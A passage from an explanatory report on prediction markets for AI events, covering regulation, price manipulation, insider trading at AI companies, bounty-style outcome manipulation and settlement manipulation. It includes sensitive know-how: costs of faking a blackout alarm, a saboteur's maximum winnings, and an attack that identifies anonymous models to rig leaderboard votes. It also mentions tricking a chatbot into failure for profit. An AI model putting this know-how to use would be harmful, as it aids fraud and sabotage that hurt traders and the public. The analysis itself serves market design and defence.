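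These bills would affect AI contracts in different ways. A ban on bets about deaths might cover "AI causes 1,000 deaths" even if the exchange excluded attacks. A ban on bets about government actions could remove the contract on a halt to training, one of the more useful and least offensive. If Congress banned bets on every event that someone controls, the exchanges might also lose their markets on model releases.

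### States and other countries

Many US states regard event contracts as gambling, which they regulate themselves. The CFTC says Congress gave it exclusive authority over the exchanges it licenses. By June this dispute had reached courts in more than a dozen states, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*. The exchanges' side had won in the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, and the Ninth Circuit had heard arguments but not yet ruled. The new rule doesn't settle the dispute. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the CFTC has separately proposed writing its claim to exclusive authority into its regulations, but the courts will decide whether the claim is right.

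Most of this legal fight is about sports, but it could also hurt AI markets because some state laws define gambling very broadly. New Hampshire's definition includes risking something of value on a future event outside one's control. That describes both a bet on next month's top AI model and a bet on a blackout. If the states win, an exchange might need gambling licences or have to turn away customers in some states, even for its most harmless AI questions.

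Foreign regulators have mostly objected to unlicensed betting in general, so they treat a bet on an AI benchmark the same as a bet on a war. Singapore and Romania have blocked Polymarket as an unlicensed gambling site, and Polymarket stopped accepting trades from France after the French gambling regulator began looking into it.

The Special Rule applies only to exchanges registered with the CFTC. Polymarket's offshore site was free to pay out on Khamenei's death, and a site like it could list the blackout contract. The CFTC therefore proposed to count the risk of driving trade offshore as a reason not to ban a contract, especially if demand is strong. This concern is reasonable, since the agency can't easily supervise foreign sites. But strong demand doesn't make a bet on an attack less harmful, and it may make it more harmful if a larger market gives attackers more money to win. A US ban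 also wouldn't necessarily hide the forecast from American officials, who could still look up the offshore price.

### Academic and play-money markets

Universities have run small real-money markets for decades without registering as exchanges. CFTC staff first gave the Iowa Electronic Markets a "no-action" letter in 1992, which means they won't recommend enforcement as long as the market meets certain conditions, such as limits on how many people can trade at once and how much each can risk. PredictIt, now run by a US nonprofit, has had a similar letter since 2014.

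These letters would be little help to someone who wanted to start an academic market on AI disasters. Each applies only to a particular operator. PredictIt's letter covers only economic indicators and political questions "not involving war, terrorism, or assassination", so it excludes the blackout contract and perhaps a benchmark score. A university would have to ask for its own letter, and the staff don't have to grant one. A request to cover AI accidents might have a better chance than one to cover attacks, particularly if stakes were low.

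Play-money markets probably face the least legal risk. The federal definition that brings most event contracts under the CFTC covers purchases, payments or deliveries that depend on an event. A Manifold trader who wins mana she can't cash out receives no payment in the ordinary sense, so the Special Rule probably doesn't apply, even to a question about AI killing a million people. Cash prizes make this less certain because the winner receives real money. But if entry is free, nobody risks anything of value, so even New Hampshire's definition of gambling would be hard to apply. Forecasting tournaments are even less likely to fall under the CFTC because their participants don't trade contracts.

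## Can someone with an agenda push the price away from the truth?

Someone with money and a motive can push a forecasting market's price away from the truth, at least for a while. Economists call it price manipulation when someone trades to move the displayed probability rather than to profit from a forecast. Unlike a wash trader, a manipulator takes a real position and usually expects to lose money on it.

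Political campaigns have long had a motive to distort betting prices. Rhode and Strumpf's *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) recounts that New York newspapers printed the odds from Wall Street's election betting for decades, along with accusations that the parties were distorting them. In 1916 Democrats complained that money was going to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds because upstate farmers paid attention to them. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* mentions a later candidate for Congress whose website asked supporters to buy his shares on a play-money market.

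Many people could want a forecasting market on AI to show a false price. A developer raising money would want traders to look confident about its next model, and it would want a low price on accidents while lawmakers debate safety rules. An investor betting against that developer's shares would gain if a jump in the accident price frightened shareholders. Campaigners for stricter rules would prefer a high accident price, and lobbyists opposing those rules would prefer a low one. A government might want its own AI programme to look safe and a rival's to look reckless.

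### What a false alarm costs

Suppose the true chance of the blackout in the first chapter is 2%, and a campaigner wants the market to show 10%. She pays the automated market maker $852 for 16,946 YES contracts. At a 2% chance, those contracts are worth $339 on average, so her expected loss is $513. A developer who wants to make a true risk of 10% look like 2% needs far more cash, because each NO contract costs at least 90 cents.

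| | False alarm: 2% risk shown as 10% | False comfort: 10% risk shown as 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator pays | $852 | $16,094 |
| Manipulator's expected loss | $513 | $843 |
| Other traders pay to restore the price | $16,094 | $852 |
| Other traders' expected profit | $513 | $843 |

The traders who restore the price expect to gain whatever the manipulator expects to lose. But they need nearly 19 times as much money to correct the false alarm as she needed to create it. On a contract about a rare disaster, exaggerating the danger is therefore cheaper than hiding it, and harder to undo.

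An expected loss of $513 is very little to pay for publicity. On 15 October 2004, a single investor on the exchange TradeSports pushed the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10, on a scale of 100, in three minutes. The price recovered within the hour, but newspapers covered the fall. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the attack cost $20,000, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, which covered the fall, cost $200,000. They count the attack as a success if its aim was to shape press coverage. That may be generous, because the exchange had announced that one investor caused the fall, and the *Journal* reported the announcement.

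A false blackout price could do more harm than a headline. The grid planner in an earlier chapter would spend $30 million on protection if the risk were above 6%. A company that sells the equipment could spend $852 on contracts to push the price above 6% and win an order that the true risk of 2% doesn't justify. The planner would be unwise to rely on a price that anyone can move so cheaply, but if she ignores it, the market is no use to her even when nobody is manipulating it.

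The sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by putting up more money. If the sponsor raised b, the sum that sets the market's liquidity, from $10,000 to $1 million, the campaigner would have to pay about $85,000 and would expect to lose about $51,000. But the sponsor could then lose $3.9 million if the blackout happened, and traders would need $1.6 million to correct a false alarm.

### How a manipulator could improve the price

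Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They start from a standard model in which dealers see the total of all orders, but not who placed them, and then set the price. Some orders come from traders who have made an effort to learn about the event. Others come from noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons and lose money to the informed traders. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who has a target price and is worse off the further the actual price ends up from it.

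Suppose everybody knows that a developer wants the blackout price to be low, and expects it to sell 5,000 contracts. The dealers then ignore the first 5,000 sales. If the developer sells 5,000, the price doesn't change. If it sells none, the dealers mistake the missing sales for good evidence of danger and raise the price. The developer therefore has to sell 5,000 contracts just to keep the price from rising, which is why the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices in the model.

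The developer can still surprise people by wanting a low price more or less than they expected. Those surprises push the price sometimes too low and sometimes too high, much as noise traders do. They also make it more profitable to know the truth, so more people investigate, and the price can become more accurate on average. The argument is that other people behave differently once they expect a manipulator. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that the result sounds impossible at first because her purchases would raise the price if everyone else carried on as before.

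This is a good argument when its assumptions hold. Other traders must have a roughly correct idea of what the manipulator wants, so that she pushes the price sometimes more and sometimes less than they expect. Somebody must also be able to find out the truth without too much effort or expense, have enough money to act on it, and expect to collect the winnings. A presidential election market nearly meets these conditions. Manifold's question on whether AI will kill over 5% of humanity, with its seven traders, probably meets none of them.

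An automated market maker can't adjust for a manipulator as a dealer would. Its formula moves the price by the same amount whoever is buying, so only other traders can correct the price.

### Does anyone know which way she will push?

Laboratory experiments have produced opposite results on whether manipulation works, probably in part because of differences in what the traders knew about the manipulator. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment with an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told half the traders one of the two wrong amounts and told the rest the other, so the group had enough information to identify the right one. In some markets they gave certain traders a bonus that rose with the median price. According to Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, the manipulation failed because the other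 traders knew the manipulators wanted a higher price and allowed for it.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid some traders to mislead observers. The observers had no information of their own and watched the market to guess whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators earned more if more observers guessed a target value, which the researchers chose without regard to the truth. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were as accurate as before. However, the manipulators bore their own trading losses, and each could hope the others would pay for the manipulation.

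Deck and colleagues removed both restraints. In each three-minute round, eight ordinary traders received a clue that had a two-thirds chance of being right. In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator joined them. She knew the answer and held a third of all the money. Whatever her trading results, the researchers paid her only for misleading a group of forecasters, with a maximum of $12.50 if they put all their money on the wrong outcome.

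Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate one could make from all the clues was 0.69, or 0.59 when the researchers gave the traders extra cash. With manipulators, it fell to 0.02. The forecasters then did no better than chance, and those with no experience tended to back the wrong outcome.

Knowing that a manipulator might be present wasn't enough to protect these traders. They didn't know which way she would push the price, because she wanted it to be wrong and they didn't know the right price. An attacker hiding a plan is in much the same position as this manipulator. A developer with an obvious interest in a low price is closer to the manipulators of 2006, at least if other traders suspect the developer is buying NO.

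The researchers deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, and they ran each version with only one group of traders. Still, the manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, probably because they knew the answer, so fear of losing money would not have deterred them.

The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the standing offers to buy or sell. The balance between buy and sell offers therefore still contained information when the price did not, and the most successful forecasters used it. A manipulator who knew people were watching the offers could presumably distort them too.

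### Can other traders afford to fight back?

One trader seems to have used standing offers this way during the 2012 US presidential election. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined all of the almost 300,000 transactions in the election market on the exchange Intrade. A single account had placed more than a third of the bets on Mitt Romney, and it lost $6,882,186.

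The trader posted offers to buy Romney contracts and sell Barack Obama contracts, and the offers were too large for other traders to exhaust. On election day they held Intrade's prices almost still for several hours, while prices on a rival exchange, Betfair, moved sharply. The trader withdrew the offers as voting ended in Colorado, and Intrade's prices immediately jumped to match Betfair's. Romney contracts had been more expensive on Intrade all along, so other traders could have profited by buying them on Betfair and selling them on Intrade, but they didn't do enough of this to close the gap.

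Nobody has established why the trader did it. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the aim was to profit from share prices, because the usual link between election odds and the stock market had broken down by 2012. They think it more plausible that the trader wanted to raise donations, morale and turnout. Or the trader may simply have believed that Romney would win. In a later version of the paper, Rothschild and Sethi call the attempt "modestly successful" but say the market still forecast accurately.

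In 2024, a French citizen bet $45 million on Donald Trump, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. This case is just as hard to judge, because Trump won, and a bet that looks like manipulation may be an honest and correct forecast.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, used a simulation to estimate how much money a manipulator needs. They created 100 traders who receive noisy but unbiased news about an election at every step. They then added one rich trader who ignores the news and values a contract at 60 cents when it is worth about 50. She distorted the price meaningfully only when she held about 40% of all the money. They also derived an approximate formula for where the price settles:

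price error = her share of the money × the error in her valuation

With 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high, she keeps the price 4 points too high.

The 40% figure is less reassuring for rare events. A four-point rise hardly matters when the price is 50%, but it would triple a price of 2%. If the formula still holds at such low prices, someone with 10% of the money could raise the blackout price from 2% to 6% by trading as though the true chance were 42%. The simulated traders also keep receiving fresh evidence of the truth, which real traders would lack. When Smart and colleagues made them follow the market price instead, the distortion took longer to fade and the price sometimes swung back and forth.

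### How quickly does the price recover?

Prices have recovered fastest when the result was near and traders had other ways to judge the odds. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The odds moved visibly compared with those on similar horses, but the bets drew almost no extra money on balance. Camerer suggests that some bettors treated the bets as information and others did not, and that the two reactions roughly offset each other. The effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

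Election markets have taken minutes, hours or days to recover from manipulation. Rhode and Strumpf attacked the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, making 11 sets of trades worth $3,116 in total. They chose which party to back from a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index, so the trades contained no information. They traded late in the evening, when other traders would find it hard to check for news. The contracts they bought rose by about 4% within half an hour. Other traders undid half of that rise within two hours and the rest within twelve. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in two linked markets at once, as someone with real inside news might, the effect lasted about a day.

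Newspapers alleged manipulation of the odds in the old New York market on at least 19 occasions. In presidential races, the price returned to its earlier range within days. With state and city races included, the odds were still unusually high five days after alleged Democratic manipulation, perhaps because fewer people followed the local contests. However, newspaper allegations are weak evidence that anyone manipulated the odds.

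Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found that prices recovered much more slowly on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they studied 817 markets, many of them about AI. They raised prices by 5 percentage points in some markets, lowered them by 5 points in others, and left the rest alone. Moving a price cost at most 200 mana, then worth $2.

At first the markets they had pushed up stood 10 points above those they had pushed down. After a week, other traders had closed only a quarter of that gap. After 60 days they had closed 41% of it in the markets that were still open. The speed of recovery in the first week depended on the type of market:

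| Trait of the market | Share of the gap closed, with the trait | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median volume in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |

Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these traits at random, so something else about the busier markets may explain their faster recovery. The difference for Metaculus also falls just short of statistical significance. But it makes sense that people correct a price more readily when they can compare it with another forecast.

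Play money doesn't seem to be the main reason prices recovered slowly. In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices may have recovered somewhat faster there, but the effect was still visible six days later.

In their model, a price might never fully recover for two reasons. The first is that traders limit how much they risk. In a simulation, 11 traders had equal wealth and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When the price was pushed from 50% to 55%, each trader had an incentive to push it back, but together they undid only about 40% of the change. The second reason is that traders may treat the new price as evidence. The more they do so, the less they correct it, and if they adopt the market's price as their own belief, they don't correct it at all.

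A false price can be harder to correct in a market that is supposed to reveal hidden threats. Election traders who see a sudden fall can check the polls. If the blackout price jumps to 10%, traders may have nothing to check it against, and they know that the buyer could be someone who has learned of a plot. That possibility makes the price worth watching, but it also makes people reluctant to bet against a false price.

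### Correcting the blackout price

If the blackout market recovered at the pace of the Manifold markets that were still open after 60 days, a push from 2% to 10% would leave the price at about 6.7% two months later, still high enough for the planner to spend her $30 million. This estimate is rough, because few of the markets in the experiment had prices near 0% or 100%. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out questions that would settle after 2025, which they thought "may be relatively easy to manipulate".

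A distant settlement date slows correction because it ties up the corrector's money. To bring the price all the way back to 2%, she pays $16,094 for an expected profit of $513, a return of 3.2%. Suppose she could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest on her stake. Even if she doesn't mind risk, she will stop buying NO once it offers a lower return than that:

| Time until settlement | Price at which she stops correcting |
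|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.3% |
| 1 year | 5.8% |
| 2 years | 9.4% |
| 3 years | 10% (she never starts) |

A trader who bought NO contracts could get her money back sooner if other traders joined in and pushed the price down further, since she could then sell at a profit. But that depends on others sharing her view, and the campaigner may push the price back up. The campaigner's expected loss over a year would reach about $27,000 only if other traders brought the price back to 2% every week and she raised it to 10% again each time.

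Bets on next month's top AI model are much better protected from manipulation, because anyone can check the leaderboard and traders who correct a wrong price get paid within weeks. A contract on human extinction is the least protected. Someone who buys NO to make extinction look unlikely would lose the bet only if everyone, including her, were dead, so she gives up only the use of her money while the bet is open.

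Smart and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can trade or stake. This would have stopped the Romney trader if the exchange could detect multiple accounts. A limit would work badly against false alarms about rare events. With a limit of $500 each, as on the Iowa markets, two people could push the blackout price from 2% to 10%, and it would take 33 people to push it back.

An exchange could instead publish the average price over the past week. If the price was 2% all week except for one hour at 10%, the average would rise only to 2.05%, so a brief attack would no longer produce a headline. But the average would respond just as slowly to a genuine warning. If traders learned of a real threat and the price rose from 2% to 10% and stayed there, the average would take three and a half days to reach the planner's 6%.

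## Could a market reward insiders, or people who cause the disaster?

The manipulators in the last chapter mostly expected to lose money. Other people can profit without being good forecasters, because they already know the outcome, can bring it about, or can influence the decision about who gets paid.

### Insiders at AI companies

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information to bet on sites such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the story, which says Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

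Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Unusual Whales considered factors including the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes the most striking cluster, in which 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch of OpenAI's browser less than 40 hours before it happened.

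This evidence is circumstantial. A new account that bets heavily and loses attracts little attention, so any list of suspicious winners will include some lucky people. But luck doesn't easily explain why 13 newcomers bet an average of almost $24,000 each on the right answer within two days.

The trades before the release of GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence. The Information found a handful of accounts betting that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Their owners may have worked at OpenAI or just believed a rumour.

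Prosecutors have charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, over his bets on Polymarket. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* says he allegedly used an internal tool to look up the most-searched people of 2025 before Google published the list. According to the complaint described by Fortune (2026), he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when Google's data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. These are allegations, but trades that follow a company's private data are much stronger evidence of insider trading than a new account that wins its bets. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) concludes that the government's legal theory covers confidential corporate information as well as state secrets. It would presumably cover an AI developer's release schedule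 or safety tests.

### The leak of the extinction statement

Insiders have also traded on news about AI risk. On 20 May 2023, a Manifold user opened a market on whether well-known people would publish another statement on AI risk by the end of the month. The user already knew that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing one. The one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

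Traders without this information quickly pushed the price from 50% down to 10%, and insiders began buying. The center asked the market's creator to delete it, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying contracts cheaply. Others filled the comments with jokes, which persuaded some users that traders were keeping the price high only for fun.

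One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure somebody had inside information, but the day before publication he still put the chance of YES at 55%, bet on NO and lost. The price reached 92% only after a signatory, who had stayed up refreshing the web page, saw the statement online.

Attentive outsiders could see from the market, more than a week early, that something was coming. But the insiders made more money by hiding what they knew, so the price stayed near 50% when their information put the probability close to 100%. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that an early leak might have left the center without a press release or a statement for journalists. That harm would have been modest, but the public gained little from learning a week early that a statement was coming.

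### Should insiders be welcome?

The case for letting insiders trade is stronger when they know about a danger. Suppose an engineer at a power company finds that intruders using AI are already inside its control system, and her managers ignore her. She could spend $852 to push the blackout contract from 2% to 10%. The grid planner from an earlier chapter, who pays for protection if the risk is above 6%, would then have a reason to act. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised his site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

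A trade is a poor warning, though, because the planner can't tell from it which control system to check, and a campaigner could produce the same price for the same $852. A report to a regulator could include the evidence. Buying the contracts also gives the engineer less reason to keep pressing her managers, because her bet pays $16,094 only if the power fails.

Attackers can also learn from the price. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket, sorted the 12,355 wallets behind them into types, and identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. It warns that if speculators can spot insider bets and react in real time, foreign militaries and intelligence agencies can too. Similarly, hackers could infer from a sudden rise in the blackout price that the grid has an unfixed weakness.

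Insiders can also drive away the people they trade against. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a blackout is 1% and sells YES at 2 cents, expecting to make 1 cent per contract. If one buyer in 99 is an insider who knows the blackout is coming, the trader's expected profit falls to zero. A trader who sells a leaderboard contract at 50 cents when the true chance is 45% would still break even with one insider among 11 buyers. Very few insiders are therefore enough to drive other traders out of a rare-event market. An automated market maker would still quote a price, but its sponsor would be paying the insiders.

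A ban on insider trading deprives the public of little of value when the bets are on release dates, since few people need to know two days early that a new model is coming. The loss is more serious when the bets are on dangers and managers suppress a warning. Even then, legal protection for whistleblowers seems a better remedy than permission to trade, because a whistleblower can explain what is wrong and doesn't need the disaster to happen to be paid.

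### Catching them

Exchanges look for people who win too often. *MrBeast fired video editor* (Pollard, 2026) describes an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 on Kalshi with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi banned him and his employer fired him. *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that in October Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary. Checking for frequent wins works best on people who bet repeatedly, because an AI company's employee who bets once, on one accident, has no suspicious record.

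A rule that the CFTC approved on 23 November 2026 should make insiders, and people who bet on a disaster they cause, easier to find. *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026) explains that US exchanges must send the agency a daily file with each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer. The file must also name anyone who guarantees the account or has at least a 10% financial interest in it. An exchange could then flag every OpenAI employee who bets on an OpenAI release.

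The first parts of the rule do not take effect until 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. Exchanges have 12 months from the rule's publication to start sending the identity files, so the deadline is around the end of November 2027.

The rule would catch an employee who trades in her own name or pays for a friend's account, but it wouldn't easily catch one who tells a friend what to buy. It doesn't cover offshore sites, where traders may be known only by a wallet address. AI companies can partly fill that gap by banning their staff from betting on company events anywhere, and The Information reports that more technology companies are extending their share-trading policies in this way.

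### Paying for a death

The fear that a market could cause the event it forecasts is older than the exchanges. In the mid-1990s Jim Bell, an American engineer, circulated an essay called *Assassination Politics*, which proposed that people send untraceable digital money to a fund attached to a named official. Anyone could submit an encrypted prediction of the date of the official's death. After the death, the organisers would decrypt the predictions and pay the fund to whoever had named the right day. A killer could choose the day in advance, so the prize would work as a bounty, although the donors could say they had only sponsored a guessing game.

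Outcome manipulation means causing or preventing an event to win a bet on it. Someone could also use an ordinary event contract to offer a bounty. Suppose a hostile group offers to buy a million NO contracts on the blackout at 98 cents, and an attacker buys the matching YES contracts for $20,000. If the attacker succeeds, he makes $980,000 at the group's expense. If nobody attacks, the group makes $20,000. The group can't choose who accepts its offer, a flaw that Bell's fund lacked. Honest traders who think the risk is above 2% may buy the YES contracts before the attacker does.

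Augur, software that lets anyone open a market on the Ethereum blockchain, gave Bell's idea its first public test in July 2018. Within weeks, users were offering bets on whether Donald Trump, the investor Warren Buffett and the actress Betty White would die by the end of the year. Augur's developers said they couldn't remove these markets. But people staked very little on them, and there is no known case of anyone trying to kill someone to win one of these bets.

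### How much could a saboteur win?

A saboteur who trades only against the blackout contract's automated market maker can make at most $39,120, the cap on the sponsor's loss given in the first chapter. Pushing the price from 2% to 50% risks $6,729 to win $32,189, while pushing it from 50% to 99% risks another $39,120 to win only $6,831 more. If her attack has an even chance of success, her best plan is to stop at 50%, for an expected profit of $12,730 before accounting for the cost of the attack and the risk of prison.

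This is little money for somebody who can cut power to a million people. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast, paid hackers a $4.4 million ransom, more than a hundred times the cap.

Large purchases would also draw attention by raising the price. If the saboteur wants to keep the price at or below 6%, so that the planner doesn't pay for extra protection, she can win only about $11,000. She could buy more just before the attack, but a sharp jump in the price might bring in the police.

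Other traders can raise the limit. If they mistake her purchases for a false alarm and push the price back down to 2%, she can buy cheaply again, this time with their money at stake. The most she can win is therefore $39,120 plus whatever other traders lose on NO.

This creates a dilemma for the sponsor. A thin market offers saboteurs little profit, but anyone can distort its price for a few hundred dollars. If the sponsor raised the liquidity setting b to $1 million, as in the last chapter, creating a false alarm would cost a hundred times more, but the most a saboteur could make would rise to $3.9 million, close to what the pipeline's hackers got.

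### The stock market already offers this

Defenders of these markets point out that a saboteur can already profit by short selling, which means borrowing a company's shares, selling them, and buying them back after the price falls. CrowdStrike's shares, for example, fell about 11% in a day after its faulty update in July 2024. Someone who had sold $1 million of them short could have made about $110,000, nearly three times the saboteur's cap.

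Comparing event contracts to short selling is fair when the victim is a listed company. A short seller can stake far more than she could in a thin event market. But she needs more money to make the same profit, because a short sale can at best double her stake, while a contract bought at 2 cents can return 50 times its price. Put options, which gain value when a share falls, give her some of that leverage. For an attack on a public hospital or a city's water supply, there may be no shares to sell, so an event contract would create a new incentive.

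People have done harm to win a bet in a few well-documented cases, but none seems to involve a forecasting market on a disaster.

| Case | What happened | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Borussia Dortmund bus, 2017 | A man bombed the football team's bus after buying options that would gain if the club's shares fell | Very strong: a German court convicted him of 28 attempted murders |
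| Jontay Porter, 2024 | A basketball player left games early so that bets on his poor statistics would win | Very strong on the fraud: he pleaded guilty, but nobody was hurt |
| Super Bowl, 2021 | A spectator ran onto the field and said he had bet that somebody would | Weak: it rests mainly on his own account |
| Airline shares, September 2001 | Unusual purchases of put options led people to suspect the attackers | Refuted: the 9/11 Commission traced the trades to innocent investors |
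| Augur death markets, 2018 | Users opened bets on the deaths of famous people | None: no known attempt on anyone |

The Dortmund bombing shows that a financial bet can motivate attempted murder, although the plan looked profitable only because the stock market was so deep. Porter's case is probably the better guide to AI. He didn't have to do anything dramatic, because he controlled a small event that other people could bet on.

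Many AI outcomes are just as easy to control. An employee who can delay a release by a day can decide who wins a bet on its date. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, publicly demonstrated this kind of control in October 2025. People had bet on which words he and his colleagues would say on a call with investors, and he ended the call by reading out the ones nobody had said yet. There is no sign that he had bet himself. An outsider could win a bet on minor AI incidents by tricking a chatbot into an embarrassing failure, and $39,000 would be more than enough reward for doing so.

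### Paying people to prefer safety

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2007) models a firm whose employees can both trade on an outcome and influence it, to predict how much manipulation would occur and how it would affect the price.

An engineer who holds 1,000 YES contracts on a product delay gains $10, on average, for each percentage point she adds to the chance of a delay. She will keep slowing the work as long as $10 is worth the effort and risk of adding another point. If a colleague with equal influence holds 1,000 NO contracts, he has the same incentive to speed the work up, and their efforts may cancel out. The blackout contract lacks this balance because most people who bet against a blackout can't guard the grid.

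In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), computer scientists Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo looked for payments that never reward harmful action. Suppose a sponsor pays a forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times her Brier score. If she forecasts a 90% chance of a blackout, she gets $990 if it happens and $190 if it doesn't, so she gains $800 by causing it. If the sponsor adds a $1,000 bonus for no blackout, she gets $1,190 without one and $990 with one. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so she still does best by reporting the probability she believes, but she no longer gains by sabotaging the grid.

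This method is expensive. Every forecaster who might cause harm needs her own bonus, and the sponsor will almost certainly have to pay it, because blackouts are rare. With 100 forecasters, the bonuses total $100,000. Shi, Conitzer and Guo proved more generally that, in the worst case, a safe method costs the sponsor more than an unsafe one by a factor proportional to the number of forecasters. Paying bonuses therefore suits a small panel much better than an open market.

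An exchange has easier but less complete remedies. It could cap each person's winnings. For rare events, this works better than capping stakes, because a $500 stake on the blackout contract can win about $12,200. It could hold back payment until investigators have ruled out the winners as suspects. Or it could exclude deliberate acts from the contract, but then the market would no longer forecast them.

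### Changing the result without changing the event

A trader may be able to profit without causing a disaster by corrupting the data, report or vote that settles a contract, which is called settlement manipulation. The best evidence of it comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, first posted June 2026). The paper studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Somebody who holds the "up" side can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to raise its price to the starting level or above. Because the payout is all or nothing, a tiny price movement can decide the whole bet.

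The contract opened to the public on 12 February 2026, so the researchers could compare bitcoin trading before and after. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows when the bet was still close to even. Within ten seconds of these close finishes, prices reversed about a quarter of their move. A price that had responded to real news should not have reversed.

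Dai and colleagues then classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time in manipulated windows when a late push went against it. The researchers identified 821 wallets that likely belonged to manipulators. Those wallets took $8.2 million from the manipulated windows in about two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

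The profit figures need some caution because the researchers identified the manipulators by their profits. The group was bound to look successful, and some members may just have been lucky. Honest traders could also buy late to hedge. But a trader whose side is almost certain to win or lose has little left to hedge, and the researchers found that late pushes still overturned such bets.

On 14 August, Polymarket made a simple change and began settling the contract on bitcoin's average price over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes stopped deciding outcomes. A group of 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Wallets that had won by luck would also have done worse later, so the change in trading is better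 evidence that the remedy worked. Longer contracts help too. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, which also settled on a single price at the time, showed an increase of only about 7%.

The largest AI markets have a similar weakness because they settle on the Arena leaderboard at a stated time. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in a 2025 study that an attacker could identify which model wrote an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time, and so vote for a favourite. In a simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The team worked with the site on defences, so the attack may now be harder. Settling on the average score over the last week would reduce the influence of a late burst of votes, as it did for bitcoin.

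### Votes, threats and thermometers

Averaging does not help when people have to decide what happened. Polymarket has left many disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote in proportion to their holdings. The system rewards voters who side with the majority and penalizes those who don't. A voter therefore has a reason to vote the way she expects the majority to, even if she thinks it is wrong. She may also have bet on the outcome herself.

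In March 2025, such a vote settled a market of about $7 million as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. A single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket said the result went against users' expectations but refused refunds. In July, voters settled a market with more than $200 million in trading by deciding that President Volodymyr Zelensky had not worn a suit, although many news outlets had called his outfit one. The minerals vote is better evidence of manipulation, because people can honestly disagree about what counts as a suit.

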